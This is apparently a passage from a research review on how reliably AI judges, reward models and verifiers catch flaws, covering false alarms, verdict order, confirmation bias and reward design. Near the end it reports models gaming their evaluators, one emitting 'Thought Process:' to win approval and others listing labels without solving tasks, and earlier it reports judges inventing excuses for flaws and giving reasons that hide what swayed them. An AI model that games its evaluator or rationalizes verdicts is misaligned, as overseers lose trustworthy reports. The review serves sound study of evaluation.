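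| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | d′, first to third prompt | c, first to third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.6 to 2.1 | −0.6 to −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.6 to 2.7 | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 2.0 to 2.0 | −0.4 to −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 0.8 to 0.5 | −0.6 to −1.3 |
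| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 1.8 to 1.7 | −0.6 to −0.8 |

With the third prompt, every model was more inclined to reject programs, and none was clearly better at telling correct code from buggy code. GPT-4o's drop in d′ is uncertain because it depends on the number of missed flaws falling from four to zero. The second prompt had less consistent effects. Mistral Small became more lenient, rejecting fewer correct programs and accepting 14.6% of the buggy ones, up from 6.7%.

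This is a criterion shift, but it doesn't show what happens when a judge guesses first. Under all three prompts the verdict came before the explanation and the fix, so the models had not written down a suspicion to confirm. The instructions are a more likely cause. Two of the three steps in the longest prompt cover what to do if the answer is no, which may suggest that no is the expected answer. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their prompts may have implied different standards, and they tested only one wording of each.

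Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, kept the request the same and changed what came before it. Three models checked mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. In one condition, the model had already audited a different solution and been asked to repair it. This lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an equally long exchange about something else, in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion moved each time, with no detectable change in discrimination, although the test for discrimination was less sensitive. The two results don't contradict each other, because a repair the model has finished is different from one it expects to make. Together, they show that linking judging to repair can make a judge either harsher or more lenient.

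### The faults the judges invented

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. Of these, 48% were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, the models added a requirement that was not in the description. In 13% they claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% they misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

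The judges were also unreliable at identifying the cause when they correctly rejected a buggy program. On HumanEval, GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in 98% of these cases, usually by saying that the program would give wrong output, but it named the right type of bug in only 59%. GPT-4o also scored these answers. The second figure better shows whether the judge found the flaw, because it is easy to say that a buggy program gives wrong output.

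To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen used the judge's proposed fixes to check its rejections. Whenever the judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, their filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the description. The filter overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, because the fix had changed nothing, or if the original passed and the fix failed. If only the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the judge could try again up to twice.

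Averaged across the models, the false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on a second collection, and from 51% to 24% on a third. Acceptance of buggy code rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the models had only shifted their criterion, they would have accepted far more buggy code. By the same formulas, Llama's d′ on HumanEval rose from about 0.7 to 2.1.

The gain probably overstates how well the filter would work elsewhere. The filter ran the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key, whereas the original question was how well judges do without tests. It also acts only on rejections, so it can't catch a bug the judge has accepted. Still, the method suits an evaluator that suspects a particular line. For the museum answer, the evaluator would have to write out the ticket sum it considers correct, 18 × 25, and would find that both versions come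 to £450.

### Verdict first or reasons first

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. When the verdict came first, they more often said that a criterion was met, whether or not it was. Writing the critique first made them stricter, so they raised more false alarms but missed fewer flaws.

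It is less clear whether the order affected discrimination. Giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, but accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models. Critiques also matched verdicts better when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues count this as better quality, but a judge that wrote its critique to defend a verdict it had already given would produce the same result.

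They then used the verdicts to train small models. Models trained on verdict-first judgments had the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was largest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. On one set of research questions, the trained model scored 0.414 when that judge gave its verdict first and 0.371 when it wrote its critique first. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were mostly small. Zhang and colleagues suggest one possible reason: a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then follows it. A hypothesis-first evaluator could make the same mistake, although the judges in this experiment wrote general critiques and were not told to name a suspected flaw.

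Order made less difference in fact-checking. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested three models in both orders, verdict first and justification first. Writing the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.2% to 89.0% for LLaDA-8B, but lowered it from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3-8B. LLaDA fills in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so researchers can see when each part settles. In both orders, its verdict settled well before the justification was complete, so "justification first" described the layout of its text more than the timing of its decision. These figures measure only accuracy, so they could hide a criterion shift.

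*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before their verdict. This generally made the judges less consistent on easier comparisons. On harder ones, many weaker judges got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

AI judges seldom reverse a verdict once they have written it. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), judges that started with a verdict and then reasoned reached the opposite verdict on at most 5.5% of pairs. The first verdict may have biased their reasoning, or the reasoning may have led to the same verdict anyway.

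Giving the verdict before the explanation probably did harm in some of Jin and Chen's cases. They found 61 explanations by GPT-4o that contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected the program and then argued that it was correct. If the verdict had come last, GPT-4o might have avoided some of those false alarms.

A judge may also have no view at the start. Villuri and colleagues looked at 924 pairs of answers on which the judge did not open with a verdict. When they forced it to choose immediately, swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice on 90% of these pairs, so it was mostly picking by position. When they let it write first, swapping the order changed its choice on 47%. Forcing the choice rarely moved overall accuracy by as much as a point, so again a large change in how the judge decided was not visible from the accuracy score alone.

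### When the judge believes the work is right

A judge can also start by assuming the work is sound, and may then miss a flaw. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 math solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They created the flaws by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps, removing from the question a fact the solution relied on, or replacing the working with a circular argument. Nine models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

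Claude Fable 5 did best, catching 83.4% of the flawed solutions. GPT 5 caught 51.6%, and the older GPT o1 caught 25.2%. People caught 74.5%. Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself, and each caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions when both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong.

The comparison with people is imperfect because they graded only problems from the easiest source, while the models also graded harder ones. People were also stricter, marking down 17% of sound solutions, compared with 3% to 10% for the models. The ability to tell good reasoning from bad, measured by d′, works out from these rates to about 1.6 for people and between 1.4 and 1.9 for GPT 5. GPT 5's low score may therefore reflect a greater reluctance to mark work down rather than a poorer ability to judge it. Claude Fable 5 has both a higher score than people and a higher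 d′, at least 2.3.

Sun and colleagues read the models' reasoning, or the summaries of it that some companies provide, to see how they missed the flaws. Often a model solved the problem itself, saw that its answer matched the one given, and skipped the steps. Suppose the museum answer had added £200 for the coach and still ended with £850. A judge that worked out the total itself would also get £850, and might not notice that £450 and £200 don't make £850.

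In other cases the model identified something odd and made up a justification for it, which Sun and colleagues call forced rationalization. One problem described a 60-mile bicycle trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution gave the distance remaining after the first stop as 40 miles, then gave the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing 15, attributed the omission to the student's mental arithmetic, and gave full marks.

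Many models gave full marks to shuffled solutions, even though the grading instructions called for strict marking of the reasoning and included a worked example in which a solution with its steps out of order scored 1. A lenient teacher might also give such solutions full marks, and people also did little better than chance when a step was missing.

These beliefs were the models' own, so deference can't explain the errors. But the researchers observed which models solved the problem first rather than assigning them to do so, so we don't know how many flaws the models missed because they solved first. Another model classified the working and agreed with a human reader only about three-quarters of the time. Solving first also helps, since a judge that knows the right answer will catch almost any solution that ends with a wrong one.

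### Testing whether the right answer causes the miss

To test for a cause, Sun and colleagues used a technique called activation patching on four open-weight models. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into patterns of numbers called activations. The researchers took flawed solutions that the model had accepted, raised the final answer by one, and recorded the activations that this wrong answer produced. They then had the model read the original solution, but inserted the recorded activations at the position of the answer, so that the model processed the same flawed reasoning as if it ended in a wrong answer.

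The verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that a right answer helps cause the approval, but weaker evidence that the right answer hides the broken reasoning. The altered solution also has a wrong answer, and a judge could reject it for that alone. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B rejected the solution for a wrong number in the final expression, not for the circular argument. A stronger test would count how often the patched model identifies the original flaw.

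Another test suggests that the model's activations contained information about some of the flaws it missed. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones using only those activations. When solutions had shuffled steps, the probe identified 84% as flawed from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, while the model itself flagged only 23%. When solutions relied on a missing fact, the probe and the model did about equally well (66% and 68%). The gap for shuffled steps looks like a failure to act on evidence, while the similar rates for missing facts look like a failure to detect it. However, the probe learned from labeled examples, so it may have used signs of shuffling that the model had no reason to treat as errors.

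The same weakness appeared in models built to judge. Three process reward models, which score a solution step by step, and one other judging model caught 42% to 68% of the flawed solutions that had right answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the earlier steps and still reach the right answer, so a flawed step can get a good label.

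### Reasons written to suit the verdict

If judges sometimes write reasons to defend a verdict, we would expect those reasons to leave out what actually influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers or stories falsely labeled as coming from different sources or dates. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the dates.

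None of the justifications in any condition mentioned the labels; they cited clarity or completeness instead. The researchers supplied the labels, and the prompt asked for the choice before the reason. The experiment therefore shows only that a reason written after a choice can omit a cause of that choice, though a reason written first may omit it too.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this by changing the steps the judge follows. Five small judges compared pairs of summaries. Most pairs were two paraphrases with the same content, so the right verdict for them was a tie. Under one procedure, the judge gave its verdict directly. Under another, it first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations as evidence, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them.

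Without labels, judges giving a direct verdict almost never declared a tie, while those that locked their evidence first did so for 82% to 94% of pairs. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges giving a direct verdict changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for those with locked evidence.

This is promising, but a judge that called everything a tie would score even better on such pairs. To show that locking evidence improves discrimination, the researchers would also need pairs in which one summary really was worse. Under a third procedure, which named the criteria to consider, padded or confident writing swayed the judges more easily than under the direct procedure. But its printed prompt still lists the verdict before the explanation, so it doesn't test reasoning first. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

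A model's reasons can also follow a belief it has not yet written down. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three small models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's initial belief by the probabilities it gave the options before reasoning. In their main analysis, of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, when the model's initial belief was stronger, its reasoning was shorter, with more support for the favored option and less argument against the others. The model also ended at its original answer more often.

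Wan and colleagues then gave one model another model's reasoning for a different answer. On commonsense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. Some of this resistance may have been sensible, because the measure didn't account for which answer was right. These models were answering questions rather than judging work, but the beliefs were their own. An evaluator told to examine the evidence before naming a flaw may already favor one, and changing the order of its output won't remove that preference.

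Reasoning helped more on problems where the model could calculate. It raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 29% to 48% on algebra problems but only from 71% to 74% on commonsense questions, where Mistral-7B got slightly worse.

### Criterion or discrimination?

Another result from the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate the two effects. In some conditions, the judges could not tell which restaurant each review described, and they gave this as the reason for about 60% of the false alarms. Labeling the reviews sharply reduced false alarms, and the judges still caught nearly every flaw. The remaining false alarms still increased when the assistant's account of its checks was longer.

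| Change | False alarms | Missed flaws | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation and fix after the verdict | Usually rise | Usually fall | Criterion |
| A finished audit and repair beforehand | Fall | Rise | Criterion |
| Critique before the verdict | Rise | Fall | Mostly criterion |
| Running the proposed fix | Fall sharply | Rise slightly | Discrimination |
| Labeling the evidence | Fall sharply | Stay rare | Discrimination |
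| Locking evidence before scoring | Unknown | Unknown | Not separated |

The two changes that clearly improved discrimination gave the process a fact it had lacked, either how the code behaves or which restaurant a review is about. The other changes affected only what the judge wrote and when, and they mostly moved the criterion. Solving the problem first doesn't fit neatly into either group. It supplies a useful fact, the right answer, but some judges then treat a right answer as proof of sound reasoning.

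The order of the steps could still affect discrimination by changing which facts a judge gathers. The agents in Oh et al. could look up data, and they did better when they wrote down possible faults before checking. A judge that only rereads the same text has fewer facts to gain, although it may notice some it missed the first time.

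## Reward models and critics that form their own suspicions

The judges in the last two sections worked from a prompt. Developers can also train an evaluator to guess flaws and check them, and their choice of reward affects which errors it learns to avoid. These evaluators form their own suspicions, so they are the closest real counterparts to the one in the museum example. Most published results on them, though, cover only how often the final verdict was right.

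### A guess, a second reading and one reward

Jiao and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Illinois, built their branch-and-rethink model in two sizes, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The model reads a question and two answers, and in its first turn it picks one to three aspects of quality from a fixed list. The paper describes nine aspects, but the published prompt lists eight, including factual accuracy, calculation, logic, working code, safety and following instructions. On one benchmark, the model picked an average of 2.5 aspects per comparison. After choosing the aspects, it writes down the critical issues it sees in each answer, or notes that it found none.

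In its second turn, the model receives the question, both answers and its notes, and decides what matters most for that kind of question. For a factual or technical question, correctness comes first, then method, then presentation. For creative writing, what the user wanted comes first. The model applies these priorities to its notes and names the better answer.

Jiao and colleagues describe the second turn as a test of the suspicions, but their prompt tells the model to apply the priorities to what it found and doesn't tell it to check that each issue is real. These instructions should help the model discount a trivial issue, but they give it no particular reason to discard a false one.

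During training, the model writes eight two-turn evaluations for each pair of answers, and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. An evaluation loses 10 points if its final choice differs from the human preference and 100 if it breaks the required format. Both turns get the same reward, which doesn't depend on whether the suspected issues exist, so a correct choice based on an imaginary flaw earns as much as one based on a real flaw.

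The researchers tried rewarding the first turn separately, based on how much the notes improved the final result. This nearly doubled the computation required, and the signal was too rare and erratic to learn from. The larger model's average score fell from 84.2 to 79.9.

### What happens without the guess

Two other evaluators from 2025 also decide what to examine before they judge, but without a short fixed menu. EvalPlanner, by Saha and colleagues, writes an open-ended plan for the evaluation and then carries it out. DeepSeek-GRM writes criteria for each question, but does so in a single turn and keeps a general set of criteria as well. The table shows the share of comparisons each model got right, as Jiao and colleagues reported it. (RMB also includes tests in which the model must pick the best of several answers.)

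| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Guo and colleagues' model, 32B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 |

The 14B model had the best average in the comparison, but its RM-Bench score is no longer the highest. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7 for a model of the same size and 87.1 for a larger one.

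These models differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which way of choosing suspicions is best. But one result favors EvalPlanner's open-ended plan. On the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, where the worse answer has the more polished style, EvalPlanner scored 84.3 and the 14B branch-and-rethink model scored 77.6. On the easiest, where the better answer also has the more polished style, EvalPlanner scored 81.1 and the branch-and-rethink model scored 92.0. Naming a few aspects to focus on evidently did not stop style from swaying the branch-and-rethink model.

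The ablations are better evidence about guessing, because they change one part of the same system. These are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Version | 14B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, then reread | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Guess and reread in a single turn | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Two turns, no guess | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Guess, no reread | 81.7 | 80.0 |

Without the guess, both models did worse on all three benchmarks, by up to 2.8 points, though the losses are small and reported without confidence intervals. This is the most direct evidence that an evaluator's own suspicions help it choose between answers more than they hurt. Merging the guess and the rereading into a single turn lowered the larger model's score by 0.9 points and the smaller model's by 1.0. Dropping the guess lowered them by 1.7 and 1.3, so the guess seems to matter somewhat more than the separate second turn.

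Guessing without rereading gave the worst results. Jiao and colleagues explain that the model then gives too much weight to small flaws it found at the start, with no broader assessment to correct it. If they are right, rereading undoes some of the harm a guess can cause.

More rereading lowered accuracy, with versions trained on three and four turns scoring below the two-turn version. The researchers suggest that the model begins to imagine subtle errors as it keeps checking, or loses track of the original question. An evaluator that counts the same oddity as new evidence on every pass would be expected to imagine errors. But nobody counted the imagined errors, and the drop may instead have occurred because longer evaluations are harder to train.

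### What a choice between two answers leaves out

These scores, like preference accuracy in general, don't measure the false-alarm rate. The model can report no issues. In one published example, it compared two answers containing the same correct C++ function and listed no critical issue in either. It preferred the first because the second had left its example program commented out. To measure false alarms, a researcher would give the model many sound answers, one at a time or in pairs, and count how often it listed an issue that wasn't there.

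Jiao and colleagues also did not measure how well the model catches flaws outside the aspects it picked. On coding questions, it picked working code 94% of the time, and on safety questions it picked safety 91% of the time. These choices are sensible, but they suggest that the focus depends more on the kind of question than on the particular answer. If a coding answer runs perfectly but ignores one of the user's instructions, that flaw could fall outside the focus. The coverage model needs separate catch rates for flaws inside and outside the guesses, and researchers could measure both by planting flaws of each kind.

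The training data probably influence which flaws the model looks for. When Jiao and colleagues left out the only dataset with safety examples, the 14B model's RMB score fell from 74.7 to 69.7, a larger drop than when they removed any other dataset.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Rewarding an evaluator only for its final choice can make its reasons worse. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split people's written explanations of comparisons into separate, specific reasons. An evaluator had to list five reasons of its own, and another model matched them one to one with the human reasons. The evaluator's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons it recovered.

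In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert gave four reasons for preferring one answer, including that the other never named the game and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3 found three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert but found none of the reasons, because it praised the layout and emojis and never counted the characters. Across the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the human ones, was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the human reasons.

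The researchers then trained two versions of the same base model. They rewarded one only for making the right choice. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons.

| | Before training | Choice only | Choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, general tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 18% | 62% | under 0.1% |

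During training, both versions got about the same reward for their choices, so a developer watching that number would have seen no problem. But the version trained on choices alone had largely stopped checking details, and appeared to pick a winner and then praise it. The difference showed on harder tests. With the larger base model, the version trained on choices alone was 75.7% accurate on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning comparisons, while the version trained on both choices and reasons was 82.0% accurate.

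Jiao and colleagues also reward only the final choice, so their model may run the same risk. The required format offers some protection because the model has to list issues. When they removed the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and produce little more than the answer. But a format check can't verify that the listed issues are real.

The combined reward does not penalize every false alarm either. It uses average precision, which gives more credit when the reasons that match an expert's come near the top of the list. Suppose an expert gave four reasons and the evaluator lists three of them plus one invented flaw. If the invented flaw comes last, the score is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75, the same as if the evaluator had left it out. If it comes first, the score is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 4, or about 0.48. So the evaluator learns to put its best-founded suspicions first, but it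 can add weak ones at the end without lowering its score. It also gets no credit for real flaws the expert overlooked.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

### Rewards that count both errors

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses labels for every step of an AI agent's work to reward a verifier directly for avoiding both kinds of error. The verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout, reads a record of an agent's work on a programming or computer task and labels each step correct or incorrect.

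About 91% of the steps in the verifier's training data were correct, which makes it hard to choose a good reward. If the verifier has to label every step correctly to earn any reward, it almost never succeeds and learns little. Averaging its success rates on correct and incorrect steps is too generous, because a verifier that approves everything still gets half the reward. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two rates instead. The table applies averaging and multiplication to an invented run with 27 correct steps and 3 incorrect ones.

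| Verifier's labels | Mistakes caught | Correct steps approved | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | 0 of 3 | 27 of 27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects every step | 3 of 3 | 0 of 27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches two mistakes, raises three false alarms | 2 of 3 | 24 of 27 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The product makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% is for correctly judging whether the run contains a mistake. The second part gives the verifier a signal to learn from early in training, since the product stays at zero until the verifier catches its first real mistake. But a verifier that misses every real mistake and flags a false one elsewhere still earns 0.3, because it is right that the run contains a mistake. On a run with no mistakes, a single false alarm reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

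The same labels show how unbalanced general-purpose judges can be. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake in each run or say there was none. The rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they published.

| Judge | Software: missed | Software: false alarms | Terminal: missed | Terminal: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 2% | 80% |
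| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 8% | 51% |

Stronger models have since come out, but these results still show that a developer can't measure a judge's readiness to complain on one kind of task and assume it holds on others. Opus 4.6 looks lenient on software repairs and harsh on terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 also often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. It correctly judged 251 of the 306 flawed software runs to be flawed, but it named the right first mistake in only 67.

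Rahman and colleagues used Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. The gain was smaller on software repairs, where Scout scored 78.0% and the best general-purpose judge scored 77.4%. These results show that Scout ranks attempts well, but not how many false alarms it raises, because a verifier that was equally suspicious of every attempt could rank them just as well. Rahman and colleagues describe Scout as balanced but do not give its error rates, and they did not train a version on the average to test whether the product was responsible.

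### When a check is worth its cost

Scout rereads a fixed record, whereas an agentic judge has to decide whether to gather new evidence. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for agents that operate computers and phones by clicking and typing. The judge reads the agent's actions and last screenshots, lists the conditions that must be true if the task succeeded, and marks each as met, violated or uncertain. If any are uncertain and none is violated, it can send a separate model, the probe, to inspect the live application.

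The choice of check can determine whether a judge reaches a verdict. In one case, an agent had to make sure that every slide in a presentation had notes. The trained judge used the probe to look for a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to show that the agent had failed. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions and probe, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

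The reward depends on the verdict and on whether the judge used the probe:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None reached | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let p be the chance that the judge is right without probing and q the chance that it is right afterward. If it always reaches a verdict, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without the probe and q − 0.3 with it, so probing raises the expected reward only when q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. A judge with a 60% chance of being right should probe if that would raise the chance above 62%. At 75%, probing would have to raise it above 87.5%. Above about 82%, probing lowers the expected reward even if it would settle the question completely. The reward therefore allows some avoidable errors in exchange for speed. A developer who cared more about rare, serious flaws would reduce the penalty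 for probing or increase the penalty for a wrong verdict.

Training the judge raised its agreement with automatic checks on desktop tasks from 73.7% to 82.0%. When the researchers stopped the trained judge from probing the application, agreement fell to 74.1%, so most of the gain depended on new evidence it gathered that way. A well-chosen question seems to help a judge much more when it can check its suspicions against the application's actual state than when it can only reread what it already has.

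The researchers also used the judge to reward an agent in training. It wrongly failed 4.6% of successful attempts, compared with 10.0% for an untrained judge in a parallel run. Overall agreement rose from 77.8% to 81.4%, so the drop in false alarms was not offset by an equal rise in missed flaws, though the paper gives no separate rate for missed flaws. The judge also used the probe less often, in 4.3% of cases compared with 5.7%. It can't change the wording of its conditions after its first look, so probing can't recover a requirement it left out at the start.

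### A second opinion on each reported flaw

Another way to reduce false alarms is to check every reported flaw before acting on it. In 2024, OpenAI had people check the output of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. Some of the training programs contained bugs that people had inserted. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues reported that the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

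In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a language model write proofs for problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A verifier then checked each proof and wrote a report that classified its complaints as critical errors or gaps in the justification. An optional step reviewed the report and removed mistaken complaints. The model then revised its proof, and the verifier checked it again. The system accepted a proof only after it passed five checks.

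With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they earned between 21% and 38% of the marks. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. In their experience it seldom missed a critical error, but it sometimes objected to steps that a mathematician would accept. The procedure can tolerate these false alarms because they lead to another revision, often just a clearer explanation. A false alarm in training does more damage because it teaches the model to avoid something correct.

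DeepSeek addressed that danger in DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system that writes and grades proofs. Its verifier lists the issues in a proof and gives a score. If the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low score and justify it with invented issues. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed issues exist and justify the score, and included its rating in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they may be somewhat inflated. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe their reward for reasons as extending this idea to questions of preference.

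Checking the flaws an evaluator reports can remove some of them, but it can't find flaws the evaluator never suspected. It can also reject correct suspicions. When Liu and Gao had a model check a tool's claims separately, the model rejected nearly half of the true warnings.

### Rejecting a proof at the first complaint

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They had a model check the same proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported an error. The method suits flaws that are easy to overlook. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of spotting a certain error, independently of the others. At least one of five checks will spot it 83% of the time, but a majority will do so only 16% of the time. However, false alarms also add up. If each check has a 2% chance of raising one on a sound proof, five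 checks will reject the proof almost 10% of the time.

The most efficient version has the model check the whole proof, then concentrate on each half, then each quarter, stopping as soon as it finds an error. As with guessing first, the model concentrates on one part at a time, but the parts together cover the whole proof, so the method doesn't depend on a good guess.

On 300 olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini caught about 68% of the flawed proofs with a single reading and 84% with this method, but its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. In signal detection terms, d′ rose slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.1, and the criterion fell from 0.5 to almost zero. Most of the change seems to come from the model flagging proofs more readily. A majority vote over repeated readings of the whole proof made almost no difference.

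However, Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the models had rejected but human graders had given full marks, and found that many of the rejections were justified.

| Model | Serious error the graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, it rejected only about 3% of these proofs without good reason, and its true discrimination is better than the first calculation suggests. The researchers reviewed the cases themselves and had an interest in the outcome, so an independent review would be more convincing. However, the result for the small Qwen model suggests that they did not simply excuse every complaint.

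A study that relies on human labels may record a false alarm when a strong evaluator has found a flaw the labelers missed, which complicates the evidence on strong evaluators generally. When a weak evaluator disagrees with the label, it is usually safer to believe the label.

The method also helped a model find better proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 13 of 42 marks on the 2025 olympiad when it answered directly. It earned 17 when it revised its proofs after repeated readings of the whole text, and 22 when the readings also focused on parts of the text. Revising with the focused readings used about a quarter less computation than revising with only whole-text readings, but nearly eight times as much as answering directly.

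### Why more judges add less than expected

The calculation for five readings assumed that their errors were independent, but real judges often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes.

By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. For nine judges to be worth only two votes, r must be about 0.44. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes, because the total can never exceed 1 ÷ r.

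Correlated errors limit each of the methods above. Five readings in which one model finds no flaw give less assurance than they appear to, because the model may miss the same flaw each time. If a ticket sum looks odd enough to make one model suspect an error, a second model asked to confirm it may suspect an error for the same reason. Running the sum as code would be a better check than asking another model, because the program's mistakes have little to do with how the sum looks.

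### When a model trains against the evaluator

An evaluator's error rates may also change once another model starts learning from it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slow that learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

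An evaluator's errors are much more harmful when the model being trained can learn to trigger them. One judge tended to approve any answer that began as if it were about to reason. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another case, models had to work out a logical rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule should produce. Some models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on as many as 74% of the hard tasks.

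Errors from confirmation bias would be of this harmful kind because they follow a pattern. An evaluator that keeps mistaking unusual shortcuts for errors would teach a model to avoid shortcuts. One that always focuses on the same few aspects would cover a shrinking share of the remaining flaws, as in the coverage model.

An evaluator may also do worse because it is judging a better model. One verifier in the survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. A developer who tested it only on easy questions and a weak model would have underestimated both kinds of error.

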